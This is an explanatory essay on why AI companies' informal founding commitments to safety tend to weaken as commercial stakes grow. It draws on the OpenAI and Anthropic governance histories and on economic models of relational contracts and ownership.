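# Why informal founding commitments to AI safety erode as commercial stakes rise

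## What a founding commitment is, and what it means for one to erode

A founding commitment is an understanding among a company's founders, early staff and funders about what the company will put before profit. Several of the leading AI companies began with one, usually some version of "safety first" or "for the benefit of everyone", but much of what they promised was never put in an enforceable form. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which started as a non-profit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In November 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source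 says* (2026).

Erosion means a lasting fall in what a commitment requires, or in how far the company follows it. It includes open breaches, changes that everyone involved agreed to, and changes that hardly anyone noticed. A high valuation alone doesn't prove erosion, because a company can become very valuable and keep its word. But putting safety ahead of profit costs little while there is no profit, and can cost a great deal at a company like Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of stock-market trading.

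### Four grades of commitment

Founding commitments differ in how firmly the founders fixed them. From weakest to strongest:

1. A shared understanding, which exists only in conversations, emails and memory. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early funder, alleges in Musk's *Complaint* (2024) that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman agreed to build a non-profit, open-source lab.
2. A published principle. OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.
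3. A clause in the charter, the document that legally creates the company. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation contains the sentence "The corporation is not organized for the private gain of any person."
4. A power given to an outside body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

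The parties to a shared understanding can later disagree about whether it existed at all. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI slams Elon Musk's claims as 'incoherent'* quoted OpenAI's reply to Musk: "there is no founding agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk". Fortune (2024) reported that Musk did not produce a founding agreement and argued that the certificate of incorporation reflected it well enough. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked in the later federal case why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", and she replied that this was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

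Outsiders can at least check the wording of a published principle, though the company can edit it. In December 2015, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same wording. In June 2026, the sentence on OpenAI's site ended at "as possible", without "safely". The surviving copies don't show when or why the wording changed, and the change may have been trivial. Still, anyone who read only the current page would get the founding promise slightly wrong.

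Changing a charter clause takes a formal legal step, and somebody may be able to sue over a violation. For a non-profit, this is typically a director or the state attorney general, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ("amoral drift" means that market pressure pushes companies to shed their social commitments). Drafters also tend to leave themselves leeway. OpenAI's certificate commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and a lawyer could argue that "seek" and "when applicable" allow many exceptions.

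Unlike a better-worded promise, an outside body with power of its own can act on its own judgement. Trustees who can replace directors, for example, do not have to prove to a judge that the company broke its word. We can call such a person or body a mission guardian, meaning one that investors did not choose and that has the power to put the mission above investors' returns.

The ranking is by legal form only, and a handshake agreement can require much more than a charter clause. Even a legal power can fail when used. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but took him back a few days later, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

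### Why safety promises are hard to write down

Some of this vagueness may come from carelessness, or from founders who wanted a way out. But even well-intentioned founders with good lawyers would have struggled to be much more precise.

Nobody can list in advance all the circumstances in which the promise will matter. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They were planning for a lab that would run on donations and spend slowly. In 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. A detailed contract from 2015 would probably have covered the wrong things. Economists call an agreement incomplete if it does not specify what must happen in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete to some degree, but a promise about a technology that does not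 exist yet is an extreme case.

Breaches can also be hard to prove. In *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023) give the example of a security guard who sleeps on the job. The employer may see it, but if no third party can verify it, a court could not enforce a contract that ties the guard's pay to it. Safety at an AI company is even harder to verify. A guard is either asleep or awake, but "safe enough to release" is a judgement about how likely a future harm is. Two honest engineers with the same test results may disagree about it, and a judge ruling years later would be in a worse position to decide than either of them.

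In such cases, the parties are left with a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship. It holds only while the parties would lose more in the future by breaking it than they would gain now. Musk's lawyer was in effect describing a relational contract when he told the judge about trust.

The standard court remedy for a broken contract, as Fahn and colleagues explain, is expectation damages, a payment equal to the harm that the breach did to the other party. This would miss most of the harm from a broken safety promise, because the other party is a donor or an early employee, while most of the harm, if it comes, falls on people who never dealt with the company. When Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, she called it a "stretch" to claim that he would suffer irreparable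 harm. She may well have been right about Musk, but the members of the public whom the promise was supposed to protect were not parties to the case. They also have no relationship with the company that they could end in response, so they can act only as customers and voters.

### Legal devices that founders have tried

Founders who want something firmer than a handshake have borrowed several devices from company and trust law.

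A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. It is incorporated in Delaware, where the law also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. However, the law gives those people no right to sue, and courts defer heavily to how directors strike the balance. The form therefore allows directors to put safety first without much fear of their shareholders, but does little to make them do so.

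A purpose trust serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a bad trustee to court, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its creator has to name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and the company's legal advisers have written that the company can sue to enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this arrangement curious. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

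A golden share is a special share, usually with no claim on profit, that lets its holder block or decide certain listed matters, such as a sale of the company. Before going public, Anthropic planned to issue a single "Class F" share to a company that its seven co-founders own. Like most golden shares, the Class F share has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so it gives insiders broad control rather than a veto over a short list of matters.

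A capped return limits how much investors may earn, and any excess goes to the mission. OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, agreed to caps of up to one hundred times their investment. At the highest cap, someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, so the limit has no effect on their earnings until the stake has grown a hundredfold.

### Breach, renegotiation and reinterpretation

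In the basic model that Fahn and colleagues set out, each party has just two choices in any period, to perform the agreement or to breach it. That is a sensible simplification for an employment contract with an agreed wage. Companies with vague founding commitments have more options, and it matters which one they took:

- In a breach, the promise stays as it was and the company does something that the promise forbids, without the consent of those to whom it made the promise. The sign to look for is conduct that contradicts what the parties understood at the time, together with objections from people who had relied on it, or efforts to keep them from finding out.
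- In an agreed renegotiation, the parties change the terms. There should be a record of consent, such as a vote, an amendment or an email, dated before the new conduct began. Often there is also something that the consenting side received in return.
- In a reinterpretation, the words stay and the company reads them differently. The evidence is a gap between how the company applied the words when they were cheap to follow and how it applies them now, while it maintains that nothing has changed.

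A company that replaces a safety test with a better one has not eroded its commitment. Many promises also include exceptions from the start, and using one of those is not erosion either.

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a commitment has eroded. OpenAI did not publish the model's internal design. Musk calls this a breach, but by his own account the founding agreement allowed openness to give way to "countervailing safety considerations". Keeping the design secret was therefore consistent with the agreement he describes if publication would have been dangerous and that was OpenAI's reason, but it broke the agreement, assuming there was one, if the reason was to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI's visible conduct would be the same in both cases. Musk alleges the commercial motive "on information and belief", a legal phrase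 for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The best evidence would be internal messages from the months before the release. Without them, it would help to know whether OpenAI also withheld details that had commercial value but no plausible use to anyone dangerous.

OpenAI's change of legal form raises the question of who consented to it. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers noted evidence that Musk had once considered making OpenAI a for-profit business himself. That evidence weakens the claim that OpenAI simply betrayed Musk, but it does not make the change an agreed renegotiation. Musk could have considered the step without consenting to others taking it, and he was not the only person who had relied on the original understanding. By his account, OpenAI recruited its first scientists despite lavish offers from Google,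 and some of them may have cared about the non-profit form as much as he did.

A safety commitment that is renegotiated to require less has eroded, even if every founder, employee and donor agreed to the change. They haven't betrayed one another, but the public, which had the most to lose, had no say in it.

Reinterpretation is the hardest of the three to establish, since the company can always reply that the new reading is what it meant all along. Timing is useful evidence. If the company loosens its reading just when the strict one becomes expensive, and keeps it loose after the pressure has passed, that looks like erosion. It looks more like honest judgement if the company also tightens its reading when the facts call for it.

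### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models of unwritten promises and of ownership can show which conditions a promise needs to survive, given certain assumptions about what people want and know. They cannot show that the founders of any real company met those conditions. Laboratory experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, because the experimenter can raise the gain from cheating and hold everything else constant, but the sums are small and the participants deal with each other for only an afternoon. Trade records cover deals involving substantial sums. When the market price of a crop jumps, a supplier who promised it at the old price has a reason to sell elsewhere, and the records can show how many did, though a delivery is far easier to check than a safety precaution.

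Statistical studies of companies can show what tends to happen on average after a change of owner or the adoption of a protective legal form. But companies choose these things, and founders who adopt a strict charter might have kept their word without one. Histories of single firms with golden shares, independent boards or capped returns can show what a device did when it became expensive, which averages tend to hide. There are few such firms, and people often write about the ones where something went wrong.

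The records of OpenAI and Anthropic bear most directly on AI, but interested parties wrote much of them. Musk owns a competing AI company. Anthropic's registration statement is a legal disclosure, but it is also part of an effort to sell shares. Court proceedings have brought out more than either company would have volunteered, but they have settled little. In Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found in 2025 a series of emails about his $45 million in donations but no contract or gift document, Courthouse News reported. She rejected OpenAI's position that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments, and called the merits a "toss-up". At trial in 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

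## Models of unwritten promises: when keeping one's word pays

Economists have expressed as a precise condition the idea that a relational contract lasts only as long as the parties benefit from keeping it. The condition implies that a company can become a hundred times more valuable without having any more reason to break its promises.

### From handshakes to repeated games

Legal scholars noticed early how much business runs on trust. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. They could plan in great detail when they wanted to, as in the sale of the Empire State Building, which took more than 100 lawyers and a 400-page contract. But they often preferred to rely on "a man's word", even when the deal exposed them to serious risks. Almost all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and Macaulay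 presented the study as preliminary. Fahn and colleagues count it among the founding contributions on relational contracts, along with the legal scholar Ian Macneil's work of the 1970s.

Economists model unwritten promises as a game that the same parties play repeatedly. In Clive Bull's 1987 model, an employer pays a bonus that no court could enforce because it wants to keep its reputation with workers. In 1989 Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson identified every such agreement that an employer and a worker could sustain. What the two would together lose if the relationship broke down must be at least as large as what they could together gain from a breach. This single condition covers each side's reasons to cheat. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy added a formal contract alongside the informal one in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993, published in a journal in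 1994). In 2003 Jonathan Levin showed that many of these results still hold when only the worker knows how hard he has worked. He also showed that the parties can punish a breach without ending the relationship, by continuing on terms that leave the offender no better off than if they had parted.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, start with a simple game. Ann decides whether to trust Bob. If she doesn't, both get nothing. If she does and he honours her trust, each gets 1, but if he betrays her, he gets 2 and she loses 1. If they play only once, Bob will betray her, so Ann should not trust him. But if they expect many more rounds, Ann can trust Bob until he first betrays her and never again after that. Bob then must weigh an extra 1 today against the loss of 1 in every later round.

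For a company that has made an unwritten promise, we need four quantities:

- S is what the company earns in each period while people trust its promise.
- P is the fallback payoff, which it earns in each period after a breach.
- T is the temptation, the one-off gain from breaking the promise now, on top of S.
- d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It is the value today of a dollar that the company expects next period.

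A company that keeps its promise for good earns S now, S next period and so on. In today's money this is S + dS + d²S + …, which adds up to S/(1−d). If the company breaks the promise today, it earns S + T now and P in every later period, for a total of S + T + dP/(1−d). Keeping the promise is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

T ≤ d/(1−d) × (S − P).

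The right-hand side is the value of continued trust. It equals the loss per period, S − P, multiplied by a factor that converts a stream of future losses into their value today. The factor is 9 when d is 0.9 and 4 when d is 0.8.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. With an interest rate of s and a chance q that the relationship ends in each period, an adjustment that Baker and colleagues use implies d = (1−q)/(1+s). At 5% interest, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 5.5% yearly chance of ending, and 0.8 corresponds to 16%. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the value of continued trust by more than half.

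### Why growth alone breaks nothing

Suppose a young company could gain $10 million by breaking its promise, but would lose $2 million a year afterwards. The table shows this company as it grows.

| Situation | d | T | S − P | Value of continued trust | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young company | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 18 | Yes |
| Everything grows a hundredfold | 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,800 | Yes |
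| Temptation grows a hundredfold, the loss from a breach only fortyfold | 0.9 | 1,000 | 80 | 720 | No |
| Everything grows a hundredfold, but the horizon shortens | 0.8 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | No |

A temptation of 1,000 is compatible with keeping the promise in one case and not in the other two. If T and S − P grow in proportion, both sides of the condition are multiplied by the same number, so it holds exactly when it did before. Higher stakes alone therefore don't fully explain why a company broke its word. The temptation T must also have grown by a larger proportion than S − P.

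Expected growth can even help sustain a promise. Bonatti (2015), in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lists growing relationships among the things that favour cooperation. If the yearly loss from a breach starts from a level of 80 and everyone expects it to grow by 5% a year, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the value of continued trust is about 1,370, compared with 720 without growth, and the promise survives a temptation of 1,000. It follows that a promise can fail when growth slows, because the company then expects to lose less from a breach.

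### How a promise that once held can fail

As an AI company grows, the temptation to break its founding promise may outgrow the value of being trusted. A new lab may depend almost entirely on a few scientists and donors who came for its mission, so it would lose nearly everything if it lost their trust. Ten years later, the gain from an early release depends on the size of the market, while most customers are paying for a good product and may never have heard of the promise. This is a guess about AI companies, not a result from the models, and it could be wrong for some of them. A company that sells mainly to hospitals and banks, for example, might have more to lose from a reputation for carelessness as it grows.

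Gibbons and Henderson consider a version in which the temptation has some chance in every period of jumping permanently to a level at which the promise fails. If the parties are patient enough, they still cooperate until the jump comes. Founders can therefore make a promise sincerely and keep it for years even though it would not survive the jump, so their good conduct beforehand is weak evidence of how they will act afterward.

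It matters that nobody knows when the relationship will end. If everyone knew, the company would have nothing to lose in the last period, so nobody would trust it then. It would then have nothing to lose in the period before that, and so on back to the start. But Fahn and colleagues note that players often cooperate in the early rounds of games with a known end, and one explanation is that they aren't sure what their partner wants.

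**Breaking a tacit agreement is most tempting in a boom.** In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984, published in 1986 under a slightly different title), Rotemberg and Saloner studied companies that keep prices high by tacit understanding. All the companies see how strong demand is before they set their prices. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for that period, and the others respond by competing away all profits from then on. The gain from cheating is largest in a boom, but the punishment is the same in every period because today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's in the model.

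Suppose three companies have agreed on a price, and each would lose 100 in future profits from a price war. In a normal year each earns 30, so a company that cheated and took the other two shares would gain 60, and nobody cheats. In a boom each could earn 80 at the monopoly price, but a cheat would then gain 160. The companies can prevent this by lowering the agreed price until each earns 50, because a cheat would then gain no more than the 100 it would lose. They cooperate partially during the boom and fully again afterwards. Rotemberg and Saloner cite American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, whose price wars came when demand was high.

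An AI lab could do something similar. If it normally tests a model for three months, its staff might accept six weeks when a rival is about to launch, on the understanding that the next model will get the full three months. If the next model does, the commitment has not eroded, since erosion is a lasting fall. But the price-fixers all know how strong demand is, so none of them mistakes the lower price for cheating. Staff and outsiders seldom know how large the temptation at an AI company is, so they can't tell a temporary exception from the start of a decline. The comparison also depends on how demand is assumed to change over time. If a boom today makes a boom tomorrow more likely, the future profits at risk rise along with the temptation. A single chance to be first should therefore put more strain on a promise than a permanently larger market.

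**The horizon shortens.** In the last row of the table, the temptation and the yearly loss are unchanged, but the company gives less weight to the future, perhaps because it thinks a rival may soon make it irrelevant. A race can be worse than that row suggests, because keeping the promise may itself make the company less likely to survive. Suppose S is 300, P is 100, and the discount factor is 0.8 if the company keeps its word and falls behind, but 0.9 if it breaks its word and keeps up. Keeping the promise is then worth 1,500 and breaking it is worth 1,200 plus the temptation, so the company does better by breaking it whenever the temptation exceeds 300.

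Expected departures have a similar effect, because the people who make the decision may leave while the company carries on. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years and ignores anything after that would value a yearly loss of 200 at 342, while the company should value it at 1,800. Owning shares reduces the problem if she keeps them after she leaves, or if buyers would pay less for a company that had lost people's trust.

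When an employer places less weight on the future, the largest promise it can credibly make can shrink gradually before it disappears. In the model of Baker and colleagues, an employer promises an unenforceable bonus for good work. With a discount rate of 5%, the employer can credibly promise the full bonus that would produce ideal effort. At 7%, workers will believe a promise of at most about 89% of that bonus, and at 10% they will believe none at all. The breaking point is about 8.5%, where the largest believable bonus is still around half the ideal one. Above that rate it drops straight to zero, so people who had watched the promise shrink slowly would have little warning of its collapse.

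**The fallback improves.** With S at 300 and P at 100, the company loses 200 a year if it breaks its word, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it can resist a temptation of 1,000. If P rises to 220, the yearly loss falls to 80 and keeping its word no longer pays, even though the temptation and the earnings from being trusted haven't changed. A well-known lab with steady revenue can replace scientists who resign in protest and find investors who never cared about the original mission, whereas breaking its word in its first year might have forced it to close.

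**The people who could punish a breach leave, or newcomers outnumber them.** Suppose 40 of a lab's 50 employees would resign if it broke its founding promise. If the lab grows to 5,000 people and only those 40 would still resign, it would lose less than 1% of its staff. New employees could also punish a breach, but only if they know what happened before they joined. Baker and colleagues note that the single long-serving worker in their model could be a succession of workers who each stay for one period, provided that every newcomer learns the full history. Cooperation is unlikely in the least favourable case that Gibbons and Henderson describe, where partners change at random and know only their own experience. A company that keeps complaints confidential moves its staff towards that case, because they learn less about how it has treated their colleagues.

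Even people who know about a breach and care about it may not stay away for long. In the simple model, they never trust the company again, but once the breach is in the past, both sides would usually gain from starting afresh. Fahn and colleagues discuss this as a problem for the theory, because a threat is weak if everyone will later want to withdraw it. Suppose that a breach costs the company 200 a year but that people forgive it after three years. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of continued trust is then about 490, compared with 1,800 if they never forgave it.

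### When the parties never agreed on what was promised

So far Ann and Bob have both known what counts as betrayal. Gibbons and Henderson call it potentially "heroic" to assume this about real organisations, especially new ones. They distinguish credibility, whether others will believe a promise, from clarity, whether others will understand it. Macaulay had already described a simple case of unclear terms. A man buys ten cars for his taxi business. The seller assumes he only has to repair or replace a defective car, while the buyer assumes he will also get compensation for lost fares, and neither mentions lost fares to the other.

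Two parties can understand an unwritten promise differently for years without noticing, if both interpretations lead to the same conduct. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry was doing badly, and for two years First Boston's bankers received low bonuses, similar to those at rival banks. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals, and Credit Suisse raised bonuses, but not to its rivals' level. The bankers thought the rule had always been to match the market, while the Swiss thought it had been to pay for performance. Credit Suisse refused to change its decision, and many prominent bankers left.

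Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, faced a similar question and answered it differently. Its workers' discretionary bonuses averaged about as much as their regular piece-rate pay. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much money there that it made an overall loss despite record earnings in Cleveland. Until then, no one had needed to ask whether a "fair" bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Lincoln based the bonuses on Cleveland's profits and had to borrow to pay them.

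Founding commitments seem unusually prone to this problem. "Safety comes before profit" and "safety comes first as far as we can afford it" lead to the same conduct at a lab with no profit. Two founders could each hold one of these views and work together happily for years, discovering the difference only when a safe choice becomes expensive. One would then see a betrayal where the other saw an ordinary business decision. Apparent breaches would become more common as the stakes rose, just as they would if temptation were growing, even though neither founder had changed their mind. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look for what each founder wrote about the hard cases before any money was at stake, but this evidence will often be missing because the founders had not thought of those cases.

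Vagueness also weakens the condition itself. If only half the staff consider an early release a breach, only half have a reason to punish it. A company that expects this division has less punishment to fear, and so more reason to leave the promise vague.

As a partial remedy, Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, recommend that the parties write general principles into their formal contract. One such principle is loyalty, which here means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own. In their running example, a health authority pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients, and then something unforeseen increases the doctors' workload. Without shared principles, the authority may feel that it owes the doctors nothing extra while the doctors expect full relief, and the disappointed doctors may work less well. In the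 model, principles make each side put more weight on the other's welfare, which brings their views of a reasonable outcome closer together. However, Frydlinger and Hart assume that written principles have this effect rather than deriving it. They also have in mind two parties who negotiate with each other, whereas an AI company does not negotiate with the public.

### When formal terms weaken an informal promise

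Writing down as much as they can and leaving the rest to trust can backfire for founders, as a model by Baker and colleagues shows. In the model, the employer can see a worker's real contribution, but no one can prove it in court. A court could verify a different measure, which tracks the contribution imperfectly. The employer can pay one bonus by contract, based on the measure, and another on trust, based on the real contribution. If it fails to pay the bonus it promised on trust, workers will never again believe its informal promises, but they will still accept a formal contract if it pays well enough.

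A better verifiable measure raises P, the employer's fallback payoff from using formal contracts alone, so the employer loses less by breaking an informal promise. In one of their numerical examples, with a discount rate of 8%, the informal bonus becomes impossible once the formal contract alone would deliver about 52% of the gain from ideal effort. A mediocre formal contract can therefore rule out an informal agreement that might have done better.

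The effect reverses when formal terms alone could never keep the relationship going. An employer that cheats then has to close, so its fallback payoff is zero however good the measure is. Improving the measure only makes the continuing relationship more valuable, so workers will believe a promise of a larger informal bonus.

Suppose an AI company's founders promised to be careful in ways nobody could fully list, and the company later adopts published safety tests. If passing the tests is enough to keep most of its customers and staff, the company loses little by dropping the rest of the promise. If those customers and staff would leave a company that offered only the tests, better tests strengthen the wider promise. The public might still be better off in the first case, since a test the company actually runs could be worth more than a vague promise to be careful.

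Formal terms can also support a promise by reducing the temptation to break it. A capped return leaves investors near the cap with less to gain from a breach. A mission guardian with no share in the profits goes further by taking the choice away from the people who are tempted.

### Who punishes a company that breaks a promise to the public?

The theory fits best when those the company betrays can also hurt it. A worker who doesn't get a promised bonus, for example, can stop working hard. The public has no such leverage over an AI company, so whether keeping its word pays depends mainly on its staff, customers and investors.

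Each of these groups has its own interests. Customers can leave, but those who chose the company for its products have little reason to do so over a shortened test, and may be glad to get the new model sooner. Investors may well prefer the breach. If a company attracts more money after showing that it will put profit first, then P is higher than S, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, and the company will break the promise however patient it is. Staff are probably the best enforcers, because they know most about what the founders promised and the company needs them. But many of them own shares, so punishing the company costs them money. They may also use their power for other purposes, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

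Enforcers also have to discover the breach. If they have only an even chance of doing so, the value of continued trust in the second row of the table falls from 1,800 to 900, which is less than the temptation. Late deliveries are obvious, but skipping a safety precaution usually causes no accident for outsiders to notice, even when doing so is reckless.

Donors are in a weak position for a different reason. Ann decides in every round whether to keep trusting Bob, but a donor who has given the money has no later round in which to withhold it. The company therefore has an incentive to keep its promise only if it cares about future donors, and it may stop caring once it can raise far more from investors.

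### Founders who care about the mission for its own sake

Many founders would find this whole calculation insulting. They meant to keep their promise because they believed in it, and Frydlinger and Hart's premise that most people are inclined to act decently seems right. Gibbons and Henderson do not exclude such motives, since they count the feeling of making a difference among a person's payoffs. We can add it to the condition as a personal cost of breaking the promise, m, so that the promise holds if

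T ≤ m + d/(1−d) × (S − P).

A founder with a large enough m will keep a promise without any threat of punishment, but m changes the effect of growth. Suppose that T is 100, S − P is 8 and d is 0.9. The value of continued trust is 72, which isn't enough by itself, but a founder with an m of 50 will still keep the promise. If the company then grows tenfold in every respect, the temptation rises to 1,000 and the value of continued trust to 720, so the gap that conscience must cover rises from 28 to 280. The founder will break the promise unless m has also grown enough to cover that gap. The result that proportional growth breaks no promises therefore holds only for promises that rest on calculation alone, and growth by itself can break a promise that depends on the founder's character.

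A conscience also belongs to a person, not a company. When the founder leaves, or loses control to people who feel less strongly, m changes immediately, even though the promise on the website stays the same. Colleagues have trouble judging how large m was, because founders with strong principles and founders with none behave the same way while the promise is easy to keep. Colleagues learn something only when keeping it is hard, as Lincoln's workers did when the company borrowed to pay them.

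Caring about the mission can also give a founder a reason to break her promise. She may come to believe that the world will be safer if her own company builds the most powerful AI before a less careful rival does. If the promise stands in the way, because it requires slower releases or less outside money, she will see breaking it as a gain for safety, and the more she cares about the mission, the more tempted she will be. She might be right, but a founder who only wanted the money could give the same reason, and her staff would find it hard to tell which kind of founder they worked for.

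## Models of ownership: who decides when the agreement is silent

A founder who comes to believe that her lab must win the race can act on that belief only if the decision is hers. Founding commitments usually describe what a company should value, but not who decides how those values apply in cases nobody foresaw. Economists who study ownership hold that the owner decides such cases unless the parties agreed otherwise. How well a vague promise holds therefore depends on who owns the company, and ownership can change.

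### The right to decide what the contract leaves open

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed this idea in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power station that opens next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term coal contract that doesn't cover ash content. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, because low-ash coal is cheaper to burn but more expensive to mine. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal without breaching the contract. He can also demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, since the power station would have to pay a lot to bring coal from anywhere else.

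The mine's owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call residual control rights. If the power station had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered low-ash coal. But the purchase would also have taken control away from the mine's manager. As an employee, she would need permission to try out her ideas and might have to share the gains from them, so she would have less reason to look for improvements.

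If founders promise to put safety first but don't specify how long to test a new model, their agreement has the same kind of gap as a coal contract that doesn't specify ash content. Whoever controls the company sets the testing period and can shorten it every year without violating any clause. Researchers who have spent years at the lab because of the promise are like the power station that buys the coal, since they relied on the agreement before anyone knew which details would matter.

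However, owners control things, not people. Hart points out that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were irreplaceable, because she could demand a huge raise before she obeyed. An AI company can own computers, software and a brand, but its scientists can leave. Their ability to leave protects a founding commitment as long as they care about it and the company can't replace them. Hart cites a suggestion that successful start-ups standardise their work until no individual matters much. If so, the protection would weaken as the company matures.

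### Cutting quality without breaking the contract

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Their main example is prisons. A contract can cover food and health care in detail, but it can't fully specify how guards should use force or how good the guards must be. A contractor can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching the contract.

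In the model, the contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage to quality. Suppose he can make two cost cuts, each of which takes effort worth 10. The first saves 30 and does damage worth 5, so society gains 15 after counting the effort. The second saves 20 and does damage worth 15, so society loses 5. The contractor makes both cuts, because each saves him more than his effort is worth. A public manager would need the government's approval, and the two would bargain over the saving minus the damage. If the manager gets half of that, he makes the first cut, which brings him 12.5, but not the second, which brings him only 2.5.

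Under public ownership, a manager whom the government can easily replace gets less than half. With a quarter, he would receive 6.25 for the first cut, which is too little for him to make it. He would also have little reason to improve quality, whereas a contractor can negotiate a higher price for a better service. Hart and colleagues conclude that private ownership always leads to lower costs, but that quality may be higher or lower. The case for public ownership is strongest when cost cuts do a lot of damage and quality has little room to improve.

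The owner of an AI company resembles the contractor, since dropping a month of safety tests saves money and most of the possible damage would fall on other people. Competition and bargaining, which help restrain a contractor, are also weaker here. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a private owner loses revenue when quality falls, and in the ideal case his incentives are exactly right. Competition can therefore make AI models better at writing code, but it does little to reduce dangers to people who aren't customers. As for bargaining, the government can pay a contractor not to make a cost cut whose harm outweighs the savings, whereas the public doesn't negotiate with an AI company and has to rely on regulation.

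### Non-profit status as a commitment

Owners cut quality because they can keep what they save, so a founder can reassure people by giving up the right to keep it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, use this to explain why even a completely selfish founder might choose to start a non-profit. A non-profit can earn a profit, but the people who control it are not allowed to pay it out to themselves. They can benefit from it only through perks, such as nicer offices or longer holidays, which are worth less to them than cash.

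Let w be the value to the founder of a dollar of profit. It is 1 in a for-profit company and less than 1 in a non-profit. Cutting quality brings the company a gain G and costs the founder k in conscience or reputation. She cuts quality if

w × G > k.

Suppose cutting quality would raise profit by 40 but cost the person in charge 25. The owner of a for-profit company would cut quality, because 40 is more than 25. The head of a non-profit who values profit half as much would count the gain as only 20 and wouldn't. But if the gain rose to 80, she would count it as 40 and cut quality too.

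Her limit is a gain of 50 from cutting quality, where half the gain equals the cost of 25. The non-profit form therefore changes the outcome only for gains between 25 and 50. Below 25 an ordinary owner would also keep up quality, and above 50 neither would. If most of the cost comes from lost reputation, the limit may rise as the company grows, because a well-known company has more reputation to lose. If most of it comes from conscience, there is no particular reason to expect the limit to rise.

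Glaeser and Shleifer also find that non-profit status becomes less attractive to founders as profits rise. Suppose that donors trust a non-profit lab more, so it would earn 40 where a for-profit lab would earn 10. The founder values non-profit earnings at half their amount, so the 40 is worth 20 to her and she chooses the non-profit. If a breakthrough then adds 100 to profits either way, the non-profit is worth 70 to her and the for-profit company 110, so she wants to convert. The commitment is worth something to donors only if the law stops her from converting and pocketing the profits, and Glaeser and Shleifer thought that American law did this fairly well. They mention that many American hospitals had converted when insurers put pressure on their revenue, so non-profits can also give up their status for reasons other than sudden wealth.

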